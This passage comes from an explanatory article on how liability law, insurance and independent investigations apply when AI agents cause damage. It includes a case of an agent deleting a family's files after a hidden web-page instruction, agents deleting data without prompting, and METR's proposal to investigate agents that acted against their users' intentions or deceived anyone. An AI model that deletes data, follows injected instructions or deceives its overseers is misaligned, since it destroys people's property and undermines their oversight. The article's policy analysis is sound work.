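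If a hidden instruction on a web page prompted the deletion, the manufacturer can't reduce its liability merely because an outsider contributed to the damage. Marta would still have to show that the agent lacked the safety she was entitled to expect, and a court may well expect an agent with access to a family's files to resist such instructions. Whether the cause was an attack or a model error may therefore matter little to her claim. Her own fault matters more, since the court can reduce her compensation if, for instance, she had switched off a confirmation step.

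Time may be a bigger obstacle than the law. Claimants generally have three years to sue, but even the provider of a high-risk system may delete its logs after six months. A manufacturer that has lawfully deleted the transcript can say it has nothing to disclose, and the presumption for withholding evidence might not apply. Marta should ask for the records in writing at once.

The directive would not have helped PocketOS, the AWS customers or Hugging Face, because any losses they had were of business data or business time. Companies have to seek compensation under their contracts, under national negligence rules or from their insurers.

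### How insurers treat an attack and an error

Insurance separates the owner's own losses from its liability to others. The invented van-hire booking company would claim for its own loss of $59,200 under a cyber policy, and for its customers' loss of $3,750 under a liability policy, which pays when others claim against the company.

Cyber policies usually cover a "security failure" or similarly named event, such as unauthorised access or malicious code. Many add separate cover for a "system failure", an unplanned interruption without an attacker, often with a lower limit. Wordings vary, so whether the insurer pays can depend on how the cause is classified. An injected instruction resembles a security failure, but an insurer could argue that nobody broke in, because the agent used its own valid login. If the model deleted data unprompted, the claim would need to fall under the system-failure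 cover. Even that cover might not apply if the policy requires an interruption, since a database can keep running without one of its tables.

General liability policies pay for injury to other people and damage to their property. In the United States, the Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts policy wording that many insurers use. Its standard form already excludes most loss of electronic data and does not count electronic data as tangible property. In January 2026, ISO added optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. A narrower one, CG 40 48, removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes libel.

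Professional liability policies pay when a client claims that a firm's services were faulty, so they are the natural cover for a consultant whose agent deletes a client's files. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for these policies, and for those protecting directors, under which it would not pay claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone.

These exclusions make the usual argument about attribution almost pointless, because they apply if AI was involved at all. A policyholder gains nothing by proving that an attacker misled the agent. Under Berkley's wording, even proving that the failure was human error in which AI had no part may not help, because an allegation that AI was involved is enough to trigger the exclusion. A company that wants cover for agents needs to check before an incident whether its policy contains such a clause, and whether its cyber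 policy pays when there is no intruder.

These clauses are understandable because one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders in the same week, and the surveys and incident counts above show that nobody can give insurers a reliable failure rate. Better investigations would help establish one.

### Who should investigate?

METR, which later took part in the outside inquiry at OpenAI, has proposed a more regular process. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. AI companies would log every incident in which an agent clearly acted against its developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review those investigations. METR had already documented 44 such incidents across major developers in a May report.

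The investigators would ask what happened, which safeguards were active and whether the agents deceived anyone. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned repairs would address the cause. METR wants them to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In the most thorough investigations, they would also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower first inquiry to release basic facts sooner.

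That is far more than the outside researchers had at OpenAI, where the company set the period covered and the main model was no longer available to run. It would also give a regulator information that a 15-day report can't. A regulator that learns only that "a misconfiguration" caused an incident can't tell whether the model would have done the same thing elsewhere.

Supporters of such schemes often cite transport as an example. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but does not regulate anyone. Wei and Heim attribute the industry's willingness to take part to this separation, the board's insulation from politics, and its use of outside experts and interested parties. US law also keeps the board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so claimants can't use a frank finding as evidence. For near misses, US aviation has a separate system in which staff report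 voluntarily to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can promise anonymity and some protection from liability.

The comparison supports separating investigation from punishment. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that systems that pursue both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals need opposite designs. People are less likely to volunteer a mistake to an agency that can fine them for it. OpenAI's admissions about the June alert are among the most useful facts in the Hugging Face case, and its lawyers might have cut them if every sentence could have supported a fine or a claim.

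Confidentiality is a harder problem for AI than for aviation. A complete transcript may contain customers' emails, passwords, trade secrets and working instructions for an attack. Wei and Heim note that sharing information about security flaws is risky, while sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning. An agent incident can involve both. With the Medicare files, for example, investigators need to know exactly what the agent opened, but publishing that could disclose it a second time.

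The full records can stay confidential. Investigators could read them under a duty of secrecy and publish the causes without the personal data or the attack steps. The AI Act's rules for the AI Office already work somewhat like this, with negotiated access to files and published decisions that protect confidential information.

The fear of discouraging disclosure is a better reason not to fine companies for honest reports than not to make investigations compulsory. Airlines can't refuse a safety board investigation after a crash. If AI companies can refuse, investigators will mostly see the companies that expect favorable findings. A workable scheme would probably require companies to preserve evidence and admit investigators after a serious incident, while keeping voluntary reports of near misses confidential and out of the regulator's hands. Wei and Heim likewise conclude that pursuing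 both goals could require several systems, each with a single purpose.
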